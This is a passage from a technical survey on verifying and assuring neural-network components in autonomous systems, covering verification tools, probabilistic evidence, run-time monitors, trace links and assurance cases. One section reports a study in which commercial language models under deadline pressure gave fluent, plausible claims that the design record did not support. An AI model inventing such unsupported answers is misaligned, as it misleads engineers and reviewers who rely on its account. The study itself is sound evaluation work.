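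The organisers set these sizes, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it, so a network can appear in the table even if no tool can verify it. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

A taxiing network with two million parameters is within the competition's size range. Choosing a useful property to prove is harder. A typical image problem requires robustness to small changes in one chosen image, so it would not cover a shadow across the centre line.

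Another approach is to verify a network together with an image generator, as in the set of generated camera images. In that set, one network produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network examines it. The verifier treats the two as a single network with only five inputs, including the distance. Engineers could similarly join an image generator to TaxiNet and try to prove that TaxiNet's estimate is always within 1 metre of the position given to the generator. They would not have to define a centre line in terms of pixels, but the proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

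A verifier's answer can also be wrong. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples (inputs claimed to violate a property), so a proof and a counterexample could in principle both count as correct for the same problem. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the original conditions exactly. The standard of proof also differs between tools. One entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after only sampling and searching for violations, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

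### Combining different kinds of evidence

Most systems need several kinds of evidence, because no single kind suits every part. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them. Engineers use an extension of Scenic to describe each component's inputs and outputs and to write its contract in temporal logic. They can then test the contract in simulation, prove it, or assume it with a stated probability and confidence.

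ScenicProver writes its proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It translates the component and its contract into Lean and generates the statement to prove. The translation handles only code without loops, built from arithmetic and simple functions such as minimum and maximum.

The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking, which must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a filter outputs the median. If two of the readings are within 10 centimetres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the third reading is. So if the radar and laser are that accurate, a short proof about the filter is enough to bound the error in its output, even if nobody has proved anything about the camera's neural network.

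The proof needs two accurate sensors. In their specifications, the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow in the air. When both conditions hold, which happens in about 35% of the scenes, the guarantees and the proof together imply an accurate distance, but in the other scenes the engineers have to test.

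ScenicProver joins the two parts with an operation that Vin and colleagues call a weak merge. It draws scenes from the whole Scenic program and first checks the weather and the width of the car in front. If both sensors are within their specifications, the tool counts the scene as a pass without simulating it. It simulates the other scenes and then calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound from all the results. This works only if the tool can check the conditions before anything in the scene moves.

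Contracts for different components combine by another rule. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, at confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, then both hold with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1, \quad \text{at confidence } c_1 c_2.$$

The rule adds the two failure probabilities. If perception fails on at most 5% of runs and the brakes fail on at most 1%, then at least one of them fails on at most 6% of runs. This is true even if the failures tend to occur together.

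### The braking car and the drone

In the second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 metre from both the wall and the floor. It must also keep approaching them when it is too far away. It finds its position by satellite and camera, and the suppliers' specifications cover good satellite reception and moderate wind. About 53% of the scenes meet all the conditions required for the proof.

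The table compares the combined method with a baseline that does not use the suppliers' specifications, after about eight hours of simulation each. It leaves out scenes that the tool rejected.

| | Car, baseline | Car, combined | Drone, baseline | Drone, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
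| Lower bound on success | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the car, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the baseline did after eight hours. The drone results show where the improvement comes from. Both drone experiments simulated almost the same number of flights, and none failed. The combined method lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19% because it added 1,980 passes without simulating them.

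Vin and colleagues describe both baselines as testing the whole system, but this is accurate only for the drone. The car's baseline simulations checked whether the distance estimate stayed within 10 centimetres of the truth, and 220 runs broke this limit. The tool then subtracted 1 percentage point for the brakes, which the team had assumed to work with 99% probability. An error slightly above 10 centimetres may not affect whether the car stops in time. A direct test of the 5-metre requirement might therefore have given a higher baseline, so the drone is the fairer comparison.

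### What remains when AI writes the proofs

The team wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, took a few minutes to write the proofs for the drone example, which is similarly complex. Engineers can accept these proofs without trusting the AI, because ScenicProver uses the contract to generate each statement to be proved, and Lean checks the proof.

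AI-written verifiers call for more caution. Claude Code also wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a claimed proof as directly. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, but they may never discover that a proof is wrong if no other tool finds a counterexample.

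If proofs take minutes, most of the remaining work is writing the right contracts and checking the assumptions. The braking results may show a wrong assumption. Across all conditions, 6.1% of the simulated runs broke the limit on the distance estimate, compared with only 5.4% in the supposedly harder conditions outside the suppliers' specifications. If the other conditions really produced no failures, the overall rate should have been about 3.6%.

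The difference is too large to be chance. The combined method put the probability of an accurate distance estimate at 95.59% or more, which would mean at most about 158 failures in the 3,594 baseline runs, but there were 220. The simulated radar and laser may sometimes violate the specifications assumed in the proof, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. In the first case, the proof would still be valid, but the 94.59% bound would rest on a false assumption. Simulating a few hundred scenes from the "proved" conditions would show which explanation is right.

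### Independent evidence and a faithful simulator

ScenicProver multiplies confidences, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. This assumption makes little numerical difference. If two claims each have 99.9% confidence, the confidence that both are correct is 99.8001% if they are independent, and at least 99.8% without assuming independence.

A fault shared by several pieces of evidence is more serious. Suppose engineers test the network and the controller separately, but in the same simulator, which always renders the centre line too bright. Both results could then be too optimistic, and neither would justify 99.9% confidence. The combination rule cannot correct for this because it uses each confidence figure as given.

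Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound only for the simulated system. Let δ be the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any outcome. If the simulated success probability is at least *p*, the real one is at least

$$p - \delta.$$

The drone simulations took about 16 seconds each, so 6.9 million of them would take 3.6 years on one machine, or less than a day and a half on a thousand machines. Engineers could pay for that, but if δ is 1%, even 6.9 million passes guarantee a real success probability of only about 99%. Reducing δ requires comparing the simulator with real measurements.

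The examples are also simpler than a system like TaxiNet. Vin and colleagues model each sensor as the true value plus an error, and the car's camera has only a small random error. Neither study includes a trained network that misreads images, so the studies do not show how well the method works when errors depend on shadows or worn paint.

### When the surroundings change

A network may also face different conditions in service from those under which engineers collected their evidence. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) connects the original guarantee to data from the new environment.

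One method divides the system's true states and the network's errors into classes. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to calculate a range for the probability of each error in each state. These ranges go into a probabilistic model of the whole system, and a model checker finds the worst result the ranges allow. The method guarantees, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the system is safe on at least a share $1-\beta$ of its runs.

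For a new environment, they collect fresh data with known true states and calculate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that the new error rates lie within the original ranges. As an invented example, suppose the original range for one error is 5% to 12%. If the network makes this error on 9 of 100 images at a new airport, the probability that the true rate lies in the range is about 75%, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. If it makes the error on 30 of the 100, the probability is practically zero, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

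Wider ranges are more likely to include the new environment, but they weaken the safety guarantee. Engineers can narrow the ranges with more data from the original environment, but a smaller change in conditions will then take the system outside them.

The method calculates a separate probability for each state, and Peper and colleagues summarise these by their median. They chose the median because a single state with little data can make the minimum very low. However, the median can hide a dangerous state. If the taxiing network fails only near a crossing runway, which accounts for 2 of 40 position classes, the failure will barely affect the median. The theoretical guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the method, so a safety argument should use the minimum, with more data collected for states whose probabilities are low.

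### A separate guarantee for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate evidence for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. They tested YOLOv12, an object-detection neural network, on photographs from a public collection of driving scenes and counted how many people it found in each situation.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
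|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate is $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$ for *r* people found and *s* missed, which is the share found after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. These additions barely change the share in clear daylight, but in fog they raise it from 22.7% to 25%.

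The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure of 65.3% because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in that situation. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 successes out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, so even this small sample suggests that the network is much worse in fog. The evidence is weaker if the 22 people came from only a few photographs, because the detections would then not be independent. An engineer could exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the operational design domain, or collect more images taken in those conditions.

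Separate figures also let an engineer recalculate the overall rate for a region with different weather, as in the earlier example of the sunnier airport.

During operation, the system may be unable to determine with certainty which situation it is in. If it assigns an 80% probability to rain, CUBICS counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Wrong labels can make a rare situation look safer than it is. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there were few real fog observations to outweigh them.

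Because the number of situations grows so quickly, many will contain almost no data. The test photographs included only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The formula still gives an estimated detection rate of 33% because of the imaginary observations. CUBICS also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so its estimates change slowly if performance gets worse. It gives no information about situations that nobody has listed.

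Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a much finer division. They split the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate the probability of a wrong classification as

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\, \lambda_i,$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is the network's error rate within that cell. This gives verifiers a role in estimating reliability. If a verifier proves that the network is right throughout part of a cell, engineers need to count only the rest of the cell as possible error.

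The results show how much the error bounds depend on the method's assumptions. In an artificial example with two input values and 62,500 cells, the method gave an upper bound of 0.49% on the error rate, at 97.5% confidence, but the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. In another example with less data, the upper bound was 0.83% and the test error was 8%.

One probable cause is that, for cells that contain no data, the method takes the network's own most frequent answer as the correct one, so a cell that the network gets completely wrong counts as having no errors. Image data makes this harder to avoid because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate only a sample of cells around images like those in the data.

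### Monitors generated from requirements

A run-time monitor checks the actual system in its actual surroundings, so it does not depend on a simulator. Writing monitors by hand introduces errors, but tools can generate the monitors from the requirements.

Perez and colleagues do this for the earlier drone requirement on motor current in high wind. A program called Ogma takes the version of FRET's formula that refers only to the past and converts it into Copilot, a language for describing monitors. The Copilot compiler then produces C code that completes each check in a predictable time.

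Ogma also generates the code that connects the monitor to ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots. This code receives the current and wind speed, runs the monitor whenever a new value arrives, and sends a message if the drone has broken the requirement. It does not correct the problem, so engineers have to decide what the drone should do next.

This design could cause two problems. First, the monitor sends nothing while the requirement holds, so a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found no violation. A regular "still running" message would distinguish them. Second, the formula counts time in steps, one per run of the monitor. If current and wind speed each arrive once a second but at different moments, the monitor runs twice a second, and a condition that should last ten seconds would take effect after about five. Perez and colleagues list running the monitors on a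 fixed clock as future work.

A monitor also needs correct inputs. One that checks the taxiing aircraft's 8-metre limit cannot rely on the network's estimates, so it needs a separate position sensor. Alternatively, a monitor can check a requirement that refers only to the estimates, like the one Păsăreanu and colleagues generated for TaxiNet.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach for object detectors, checking two requirements on each new video frame. If the detector is more than 80% confident in an object away from the edges of the picture, it must have detected that object in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. The boxes around an object in successive frames must also overlap by at least 30%.

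The monitor ran in a driving simulator on scenes that often confuse detectors, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. Each check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about 600 microseconds with ten, which is still fast enough for a camera that takes ten images a second. The time can grow exponentially with the number of objects that a formula compares at once, so engineers have to keep the formulas simple.

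Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the monitor's speed but not how many dangerous errors it caught. Both requirements apply only to objects that the detector has reported. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses her in the next, the monitor can raise an alarm when the detector finds her again, but it raises no alarm if the detector never finds her at all.

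## Trace links from requirements to data, trained networks and test results

Suppose an engineer finds a test result showing that 99.3% of TaxiNet's estimates were within 1 metre of the true value. The result is useful only if the engineer can find out which trained network made the estimates, which images it was given and which requirement the test was for. A *trace link* is a recorded, typed relation between two engineering items, such as "this test verifies that requirement". The engineer can find this information by following a chain of trace links from the test result.

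### Types of link and their direction

Each type of link has a direction, which SysML draws as an arrow.

| Type | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | A derived requirement | Its source requirement | Limit on the estimator's errors → 8-metre limit |
| Satisfy | A part of the design | A requirement | Position estimator → limit on its errors |
| Verify | A test case | A requirement | Simulated taxiing runs → 8-metre limit |
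| Refine | A more detailed description | A requirement | Diagram of the controller's states → "shall return to the line" |
| Allocate | A function | The part that performs it | "Estimate the position" → position estimator |

The direction of a trace link determines what an engineer has to review after a change. If the 8-metre limit becomes 6 metres, an engineer has to review every requirement derived from it. If only the estimator's limit changes, the 8-metre limit stays the same, but someone must check that the estimator's new limit still supports it.

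SysML version 1 also has a general "trace" link, which can join a requirement to anything. In *Digital Requirements Engineering with an INCOSE-Derived SysML Meta-Model*, Wheaton and Herber (2024) note that the standard discourages using this link because it is ambiguous. A trace link between a set of images and an accuracy requirement could mean that the team used the images to train the network or to test it. An engineer who confuses the two could mistake training performance for independent evidence.

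### A link and the reason for it

A link records that two items are related, but not why. For example, the earlier constraint on the estimate, which allows at most five wrong signs in a row, derives from the 8-metre limit. A link between the two would not record the reason for choosing five, which is that the aircraft is calculated to drift only about 0.9 metres during five images.

Suppose the manufacturer fits a cheaper camera that takes five images a second instead of ten. Five wrong signs now last a full second, and the aircraft drifts 1.7 metres. The link from the constraint to the 8-metre limit is still correct, but the calculation that connects them has changed. A tool that stores only the link cannot detect this. If the engineer also stores the calculation, with the camera's rate as an input, the tool can repeat it and report the larger drift.

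Satisfy links have the same limitation. *ReqToCode* (2026) presents a method for placing references to requirements directly in program code. It distinguishes checking that a declared link exists, which ordinary software can do, from judging whether the code plausibly does what the requirement intends, which the paper suggests language models could help with.

### The chain for a learned component

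For a handwritten controller, an engineer can follow a satisfy link to the lines of code that implement the requirement. For a neural network, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán proposed three possible endpoints for the links in a contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017): a "safety cage" around the network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the examples used to train and test it.

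Requirements can rarely be linked to particular weights inside the network. Links to training images show what the network learned from, but not how well it learned, so the chain also needs to include the trained network and its test results. The labels and figures in the following example are invented.

| Item | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement R1 | The nose wheel shall stay within 8 metres of the centre line | Derives from the safety constraint |
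| Component requirement R2 | In daylight, at least 99% of distance estimates shall be within 1 metre of the truth | Derives from R1 |
| Data requirement D1 | The training data shall include at least 2,000 images with the aircraft's own shadow | Derives from R2 |
| Dataset version DS4 | 60,000 labelled images | Satisfies D1 |
| Training run T12 | One execution of the training program, with its settings | Used DS4 |
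| Trained network N12 | A file of weights | Produced by T12, satisfies R2 |
| Evaluation set E3 | 10,000 labelled images that are not in DS4 | Used by V7 |
| Result V7 | 99.3% of estimates within 1 metre | Verifies R2, tested N12 |

The links "used", "produced by" and "tested" record where an item came from (its *provenance*). They are not among the five types above. Without the "tested" link, V7 would appear to be evidence about every network the team ever puts in the estimator.

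Many teams already record part of this chain automatically. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes tools such as MLflow, which store settings and the versions of datasets and networks. These tools record little about individual images, such as whether a particular photograph was used in a training run.

Their own system, FG-Trac, records whether each example served for training, validation or testing, and which events and network versions it was involved in. It also estimates how a training example *a* affected the network's answer on another example *b*:

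$$I(a, b) = \sum_{c} g_c(a) \cdot g_c(b).$$

Each *c* is a checkpoint, a point during training at which the program saves the weights. The gradient $g_c(a)$ lists how the network's error on *a* would change if each of those weights increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case a change of weights that reduces the error on *a* also tends to reduce it on *b*. If the score is negative, a change that reduces the error on one tends to increase it on the other. After a bad estimate in shadow, an engineer could look for training images with strongly negative scores, which may include wrongly labelled ones. The scores are estimates from a few checkpoints, so they can help the engineer choose which images to check, but they don't prove that those images caused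 the bad estimate.

FG-Trac also lets an auditor detect whether anyone has altered a record. It computes a *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes, and combines the hashes into a single code that it stores on a blockchain. These codes cannot reveal a record that was wrong from the start. In tests that included two medical datasets, the additional recording did not reduce the networks' predictive performance.

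### What a query can find

Two questions account for much of the practical use of trace links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report from a telecommunications company, explains that links between requirements and tests measure coverage, while links between code and tests show what a change affects. For a learned component, both queries have to take account of the installed network. If that network is $n^*$, the requirements on it that lack a current test are

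$$\{\, r : \text{no result } v \text{ both verifies } r \text{ and tested } n^* \,\},$$

and the results that have lapsed are

$$\{\, v : v \text{ tested some network } n \ne n^* \,\}.$$

With N12 installed, the first query returns R1, because nobody has yet recorded a taxiing test. The second returns nothing. Suppose the team then adds images of a crossing runway, producing dataset DS5, and trains network N13 on it. Once N13 is installed, the first query returns both R1 and R2, and the second returns V7.

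The consequences differ for other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence or item | After N13 replaces N12 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of N12 on E3 | Lapses |
| Simulated taxiing runs with N12 | Lapse |
| Measured processing time of N12 | Lapses, and matters most if N13 is larger |
| Check that DS4 satisfies D1 | Still true of DS4, but DS5 needs its own check |
| Tests of the controller's program alone | Remain valid |
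| Assumption about estimates, calculated from the controller and the aircraft's motion | Remains valid, but N13 has to be checked against it |
| Evaluation set E3 | Remains usable if none of its images are in DS5 |

A team can easily break the last condition by finding N12's worst errors in E3 and adding those images to the training data. A good score for N13 on E3 would then partly reflect training on the test images. If the records list images individually, a query can find any that appear in both sets, but near-identical images from the same recording need a separate search.

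A lapsed result is still a correct record of the old network. If N13 turns out to be worse and the team reinstalls N12, V7 applies again, provided that nothing else it depends on has changed. Lapsed results should therefore stay in the system model with their links.

Simple queries can flag too much. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, Sahar Kokaly proposes recording on each link which changes affect it, so that renaming an element, for example, does not trigger a review. This helps less with retraining, because an engineer usually cannot show that new weights leave a particular behaviour unchanged. Kokaly also says that changes that add elements are difficult to handle, because the new elements have no links to follow yet. Adding a second camera to the taxiing aircraft would be such a change.

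### VNVSPEC

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source program for software teams that are unlikely to adopt SysML. Teams using it keep their requirements as structured data beside their code. Each requirement has typed fields for its text, rationale, verification method, acceptance criteria and priority. The program rejects any link that would complete a cycle, so a requirement cannot derive from itself through a chain of others.

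Tests, proofs and inspections produce evidence records, each with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A skipped test counts as inconclusive, and so does a requirement that should have a test but has none. Under the default policy, the overall verdict is a pass only if there is at least one record and every record passes.

The main example is a service that diagnoses illness from medical images. Under one user requirement, the service must not return a diagnosis when the image quality is outside its operational design domain. A neural network gives each image a blur score, and the service abstains if the score is above 0.35. The team derives a more detailed requirement that the service abstain on every blurred image in a test set, and links an automated test to this requirement.

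Another requirement covers small disturbances. For each blurred image in a set, the score must stay above 0.35 even if every pixel changes by up to 8/255 of its full range. No finite set of tests can establish this, so the team uses a network verifier. The team records a pass if the verifier proves the property for every image. If the verifier finds no proof, the team records the result as inconclusive, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. The team records a fail only if it has a disturbed image that scores 0.35 or lower.

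Verdicts do not carry over between linked requirements. The detailed requirement can pass while the user requirement above it remains inconclusive, because nobody has tested the user requirement directly. This design is reasonable, because passing the user requirement automatically would be risky. A service that abstains on every blurred image might still diagnose from an image that is too dark or shows the wrong part of the body. But a service that diagnoses from a blurred image fails both requirements.

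Some gaps in VNVSPEC could leave a false impression of safety. Evidence never expires, so the result of an old taxiing trial with real hardware could stay in the record indefinitely. This matters little for automated tests, which the team is supposed to repeat after every change to the code. Unlike two of the older tools in the paper's comparison, VNVSPEC also does not mark links as suspect when a requirement changes. When it compares two versions of a project, it omits tests that used to pass and are now inconclusive.

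The most serious gap is in VNVSPEC's adapters for neural networks written with PyTorch and Hugging Face, two widely used sets of machine-learning tools. By default, these adapters record a pass without checking the acceptance criteria. If a team connected TaxiNet this way and forgot to write its own check, R2 would pass regardless of the error rate.

The program is fast enough for frequent use. With 10,000 artificial requirements on a two-core machine, it built the graph of links in 0.12 seconds and checked the wording of every requirement in 0.35 seconds. Loading the file took 10.2 seconds and saving it took 5.4 seconds. But the wording check is shallow. When Arief and colleagues added a second "shall" clause to each of 36 requirements, the check detected none of the added clauses. It flagged "fast and user-friendly" in 17 of 36 cases, only because of the word "and".

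The team also applied VNVSPEC to its own 36 requirements, and all of them now have passing evidence. The project's history shows no change that this check blocked, so it is still unclear how often VNVSPEC catches real mistakes. Nobody has measured how much work it saves or adds for an independent team.

### AI readers and the Apollo 11 model

Trace links and recorded reasons matter more when a language model answers questions about a design, because it can give a plausible reason that nobody recorded. Gower, Henshaw and Ji tested this in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026) on a public SysML version 2 reconstruction of the Apollo 11 mission, which they chose as a good example of current practice.

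The reconstruction includes a requirement for five F-1 engines on the rocket's first stage, with an explanation in ordinary text that they provide the thrust to lift the rocket. Elsewhere it gives a minimum lift-off thrust of 34.5 meganewtons and a thrust of 6,770 kilonewtons per engine. It has no machine-readable link deriving the number of engines from these figures, and no record of the safety margin or of why the designers rejected four or six engines.

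The figures also conflict. Five engines give

$$5 \times 6.77 = 33.85 \text{ meganewtons},$$

which is 0.65 below the stated minimum. Nothing in the system model calculates the total or flags the difference. The real rocket flew, so the likely fault is in the recorded figures or the conditions they refer to. An engineer would need the sources to find out which. According to Gower and colleagues, the engine figure comes from a flight evaluation report and the choice between four and five engines from committee papers of 1961, both outside the reconstruction.

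The team asked three commercial language models 15 questions of this kind. When the prompts added pressure, such as a deadline, 9 of 15 answers contained claims that the system model did not support. The invented claims were all historically plausible, and the strongest language model's were the most fluent. A reviewer could easily accept such an answer without any project record to support it, especially if it happened to be true.

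Gower and colleagues propose five criteria for a record that avoids this problem:

| Criterion | What the record should make clear |
|---|---|
| Derivation and rationale | How a value follows from a requirement, with the margins and alternatives considered |
| Status | Whether a value is a target, an assumption, a placeholder or a verified result |
| Provenance | Who produced the value, by what method and from what evidence |
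| Completeness and reachability | Where to find everything needed to complete the derivation |
| Control of contributions | Whether an AI system proposed the entry, and who reviewed it |

In the taxiing chain, status would distinguish the 99% that R2 requires from the 99.3% that the team measured. Without it, a reader could report the target as a measured result, because both percentages are attached to the same component.

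The researchers wrote information for the first four criteria by hand and added it to the Apollo record. When the prompt also included a "governed instruction", only 1 of 45 answers lacked support. The added information also halved the failures under pressure. These results are encouraging, but the instruction may account for part of the first one, and a hand-written layer for a single system model may be better than what a busy project would produce. Gower and colleagues plan to compare the same record with and without the added information. They say they will treat their claim as refuted if the information brings no improvement in two measures, one of which is correctly declining to answer.

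The fifth criterion, which would keep an AI system's proposals separate until someone other than the proposer had reviewed them, is an untested hypothesis. The criteria also don't cover change over time. A value can have a derivation, status and source and still become outdated when someone revises the requirement behind it, as V7 does when N13 replaces N12. Gower and colleagues say the first extension their framework needs is a way to mark such values as suspect.

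### Measured benefits and costs

The best-known experiment on the benefit of trace links is reported in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). In it, 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, and half of the tasks came with links from requirements to code. With links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the results reflect how well they found and understood the relevant code more than how well they could program.

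*Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment closer to safety engineering. It used links between safety requirements and SysML designs to extract only the parts of a design that an inspector needs for a given requirement. Inspectors with these extracts were more often correct about whether the design met the requirement, were more certain of their decisions and needed less effort. Because they received shorter extracts as well as links, the experiment does not show what the links would achieve alone.

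Mäder later described, in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a follow-up study of 24 open-source projects that found a significant relation between how complete a component's links were and its defect rate. The cause is less certain than in the experiments, since careful teams may both record more links and write better code. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) reviewed 63 studies and found 10 reporting that traceability could reduce cost, effort and time.

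These figures exclude the work of recording the links and keeping them correct. In an invented example, if a typical change takes 10 hours, links reduce this by 24%, and recording the links took 120 hours, the time saved would equal the recording time after 50 changes. This is hard to calculate in advance because, as *Value-Based Requirements Traceability* points out, companies usually do not know the long-term uses of a link when they record it. The people who record links also often do not benefit from them, which Gower and colleagues give as a reason why earlier attempts failed.

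Trace links are often poor even when a regulator asks for them. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of documents that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of medical devices. Almost all the documents had serious deficiencies, including missing and redundant links.

Language models can reduce the work by proposing links, but someone has to check them. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), an AI tool given one prompt found 61.0% of the true links in a test project and produced 314 proposals to check. With a less cautious prompt, it found 87.3% but produced 1,141 proposals, so each extra true link required about ten extra checks. *TraceLLM* (2026) concludes that fully automatic methods are not yet good enough to use without review in large systems.

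Whether a missing link or a false one is worse depends on the query, since a missing link can hide a test that the team needs to repeat after a change, while a false link can make an untested requirement look tested. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) reports a further risk in multi-step chains, where language models identified both ends but got the steps between them wrong in 13% to 87% of cases. Newer language models may do better, but a project can avoid much of the problem for learned components by having the training program record which dataset it reads and which weights it writes as it runs. People then need to explain why the requirements derive from one another.

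### Complete links and an unsafe aircraft

Suppose the team does all this for the taxiing aircraft. N12 is installed, V7 shows that 99.3% of its estimates are within 1 metre, and a new result, V8, shows that the aircraft never left the taxiway in 500 simulated taxiing runs. R1 and R2 both have current tests. Every link is present and correct, and neither query returns anything.

The 0.7% of estimates outside the limit amount to 70 images. If these images all come from one crossing runway, one after another, the estimates are wrong for 7 seconds at ten images a second. If the wrong estimates lead the controller to hold the aircraft 15 degrees off the line at 5 metres per second, the aircraft drifts about 9 metres and leaves the taxiway. V8 did not reveal this because none of its 500 runs included a crossing runway.

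Every link in this example is correct. R2 derives from R1, but a system can meet R2 without meeting R1, because the 99% limit allows consecutive errors. V8 tests R1, but only on some of the taxiways where the aircraft will operate. An engineer could find the problem by looking at the 70 failed images as well as the verdict. If the operational design domain lists crossing runways, and each result links to the conditions it covers, a query can also find that V8 omits one of them.

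A query cannot find a condition that nobody has recorded. If the hazard analysis omits the parked fuel truck, the system model will have no requirement about trucks, so a query will not show that a test is missing. For recorded requirements, the engineers can write down why meeting R2 should be enough to meet R1 and why 500 runs should represent taxiing in service. They would then have to state that errors do not occur in succession and that crossing runways make no difference, and other people could dispute those claims. An assurance case records such reasons alongside the trace links.

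## Assurance cases built on system models

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. An assurance case gives reasons that trace links do not, such as why an aircraft whose network meets the limit on its errors (R2) should also meet the 8-metre limit (R1).

### Goal Structuring Notation

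Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each element of an argument. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe the main elements:

- A *goal* is a claim about the system, such as "the aircraft stays on its taxiway".
- A *strategy* explains how several smaller claims establish a larger one.
- *Context* is information that a claim or strategy depends on, such as the operating conditions.
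- An *assumption* is a statement that a strategy relies on.
- A *solution* is a piece of evidence, such as a test result.

A diamond marks a claim that nobody has developed further. Two claims may share the same evidence, but a chain of claims must not lead back to itself. Part of a case for the taxiing aircraft might contain these elements:

| Label | Element | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
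| G1 | Goal | The aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line while steering by camera | – |
| C1 | Context | Daylight, dry pavement and a continuous painted line | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue that large errors are rare and scattered, and that the controller can recover from them | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | At least 99% of estimates are within 1 metre of the truth | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Test result V7 | G2 |
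| G3 | Goal | At most five estimates in any 3 seconds are wrong by more than 1 metre | S1 |
| G4 | Goal | The controller keeps the aircraft within 8 metres if G2 and G3 hold | S1 |

Result V7 supports G2, and simulations of the controller could support G4. Nothing supports G3, so it gets a diamond. The 70 consecutive errors on a crossing runway in the earlier example would make G3 false. The trace link between R2 and R1 had no place for a claim like G3, but an engineer who writes out the strategy may notice that the argument needs it.

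The engineer could still leave G3 out. A related notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence makes this harder by calling for a *side claim*, which justifies the step from the smaller claims to the larger one. Without G3, the side claim would be that 99% accuracy is enough to keep the aircraft within 8 metres, and a reviewer could challenge that directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use this notation in argument templates for autonomous systems. They often omit side claims to keep their outlines short, but write that a real application would need them.

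### Checking claims against the system model

A hand-drawn assurance case becomes outdated when the design changes. Resolute, the assurance-case extension for AADL, instead generates the case from the system model and a set of rules. The following illustrative rule, in Resolute's notation, is for a taxiing aircraft in which a run-time monitor checks the network's estimates before passing them to the controller.

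```
only_monitored_inputs(x : component) <=
  ** "Every input to " x " comes from the monitor" **
  forall (k : connection).
    (parent(destination(k)) = x) =>
      is_monitor(parent(source(k)))
```

The first line names a claim about a component `x`, and the symbol `<=` means "holds if". The text between the double asterisks becomes the wording of the claim in the finished case. The `forall` line makes Resolute check every connection `k` in the AADL model. If `x` is at the receiving end, the monitor must be at the sending end. The engineer identifies the monitor in a separate function, `is_monitor`.

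The engineer then uses Resolute to prove the claim for the controller. The controller's only input comes from the monitor, so the claim holds. If a colleague later connects the network directly to the controller, Resolute finds a second input, which does not come from the monitor. It then marks the claim and any claim that depends on it as failed, even though the rule has not changed.

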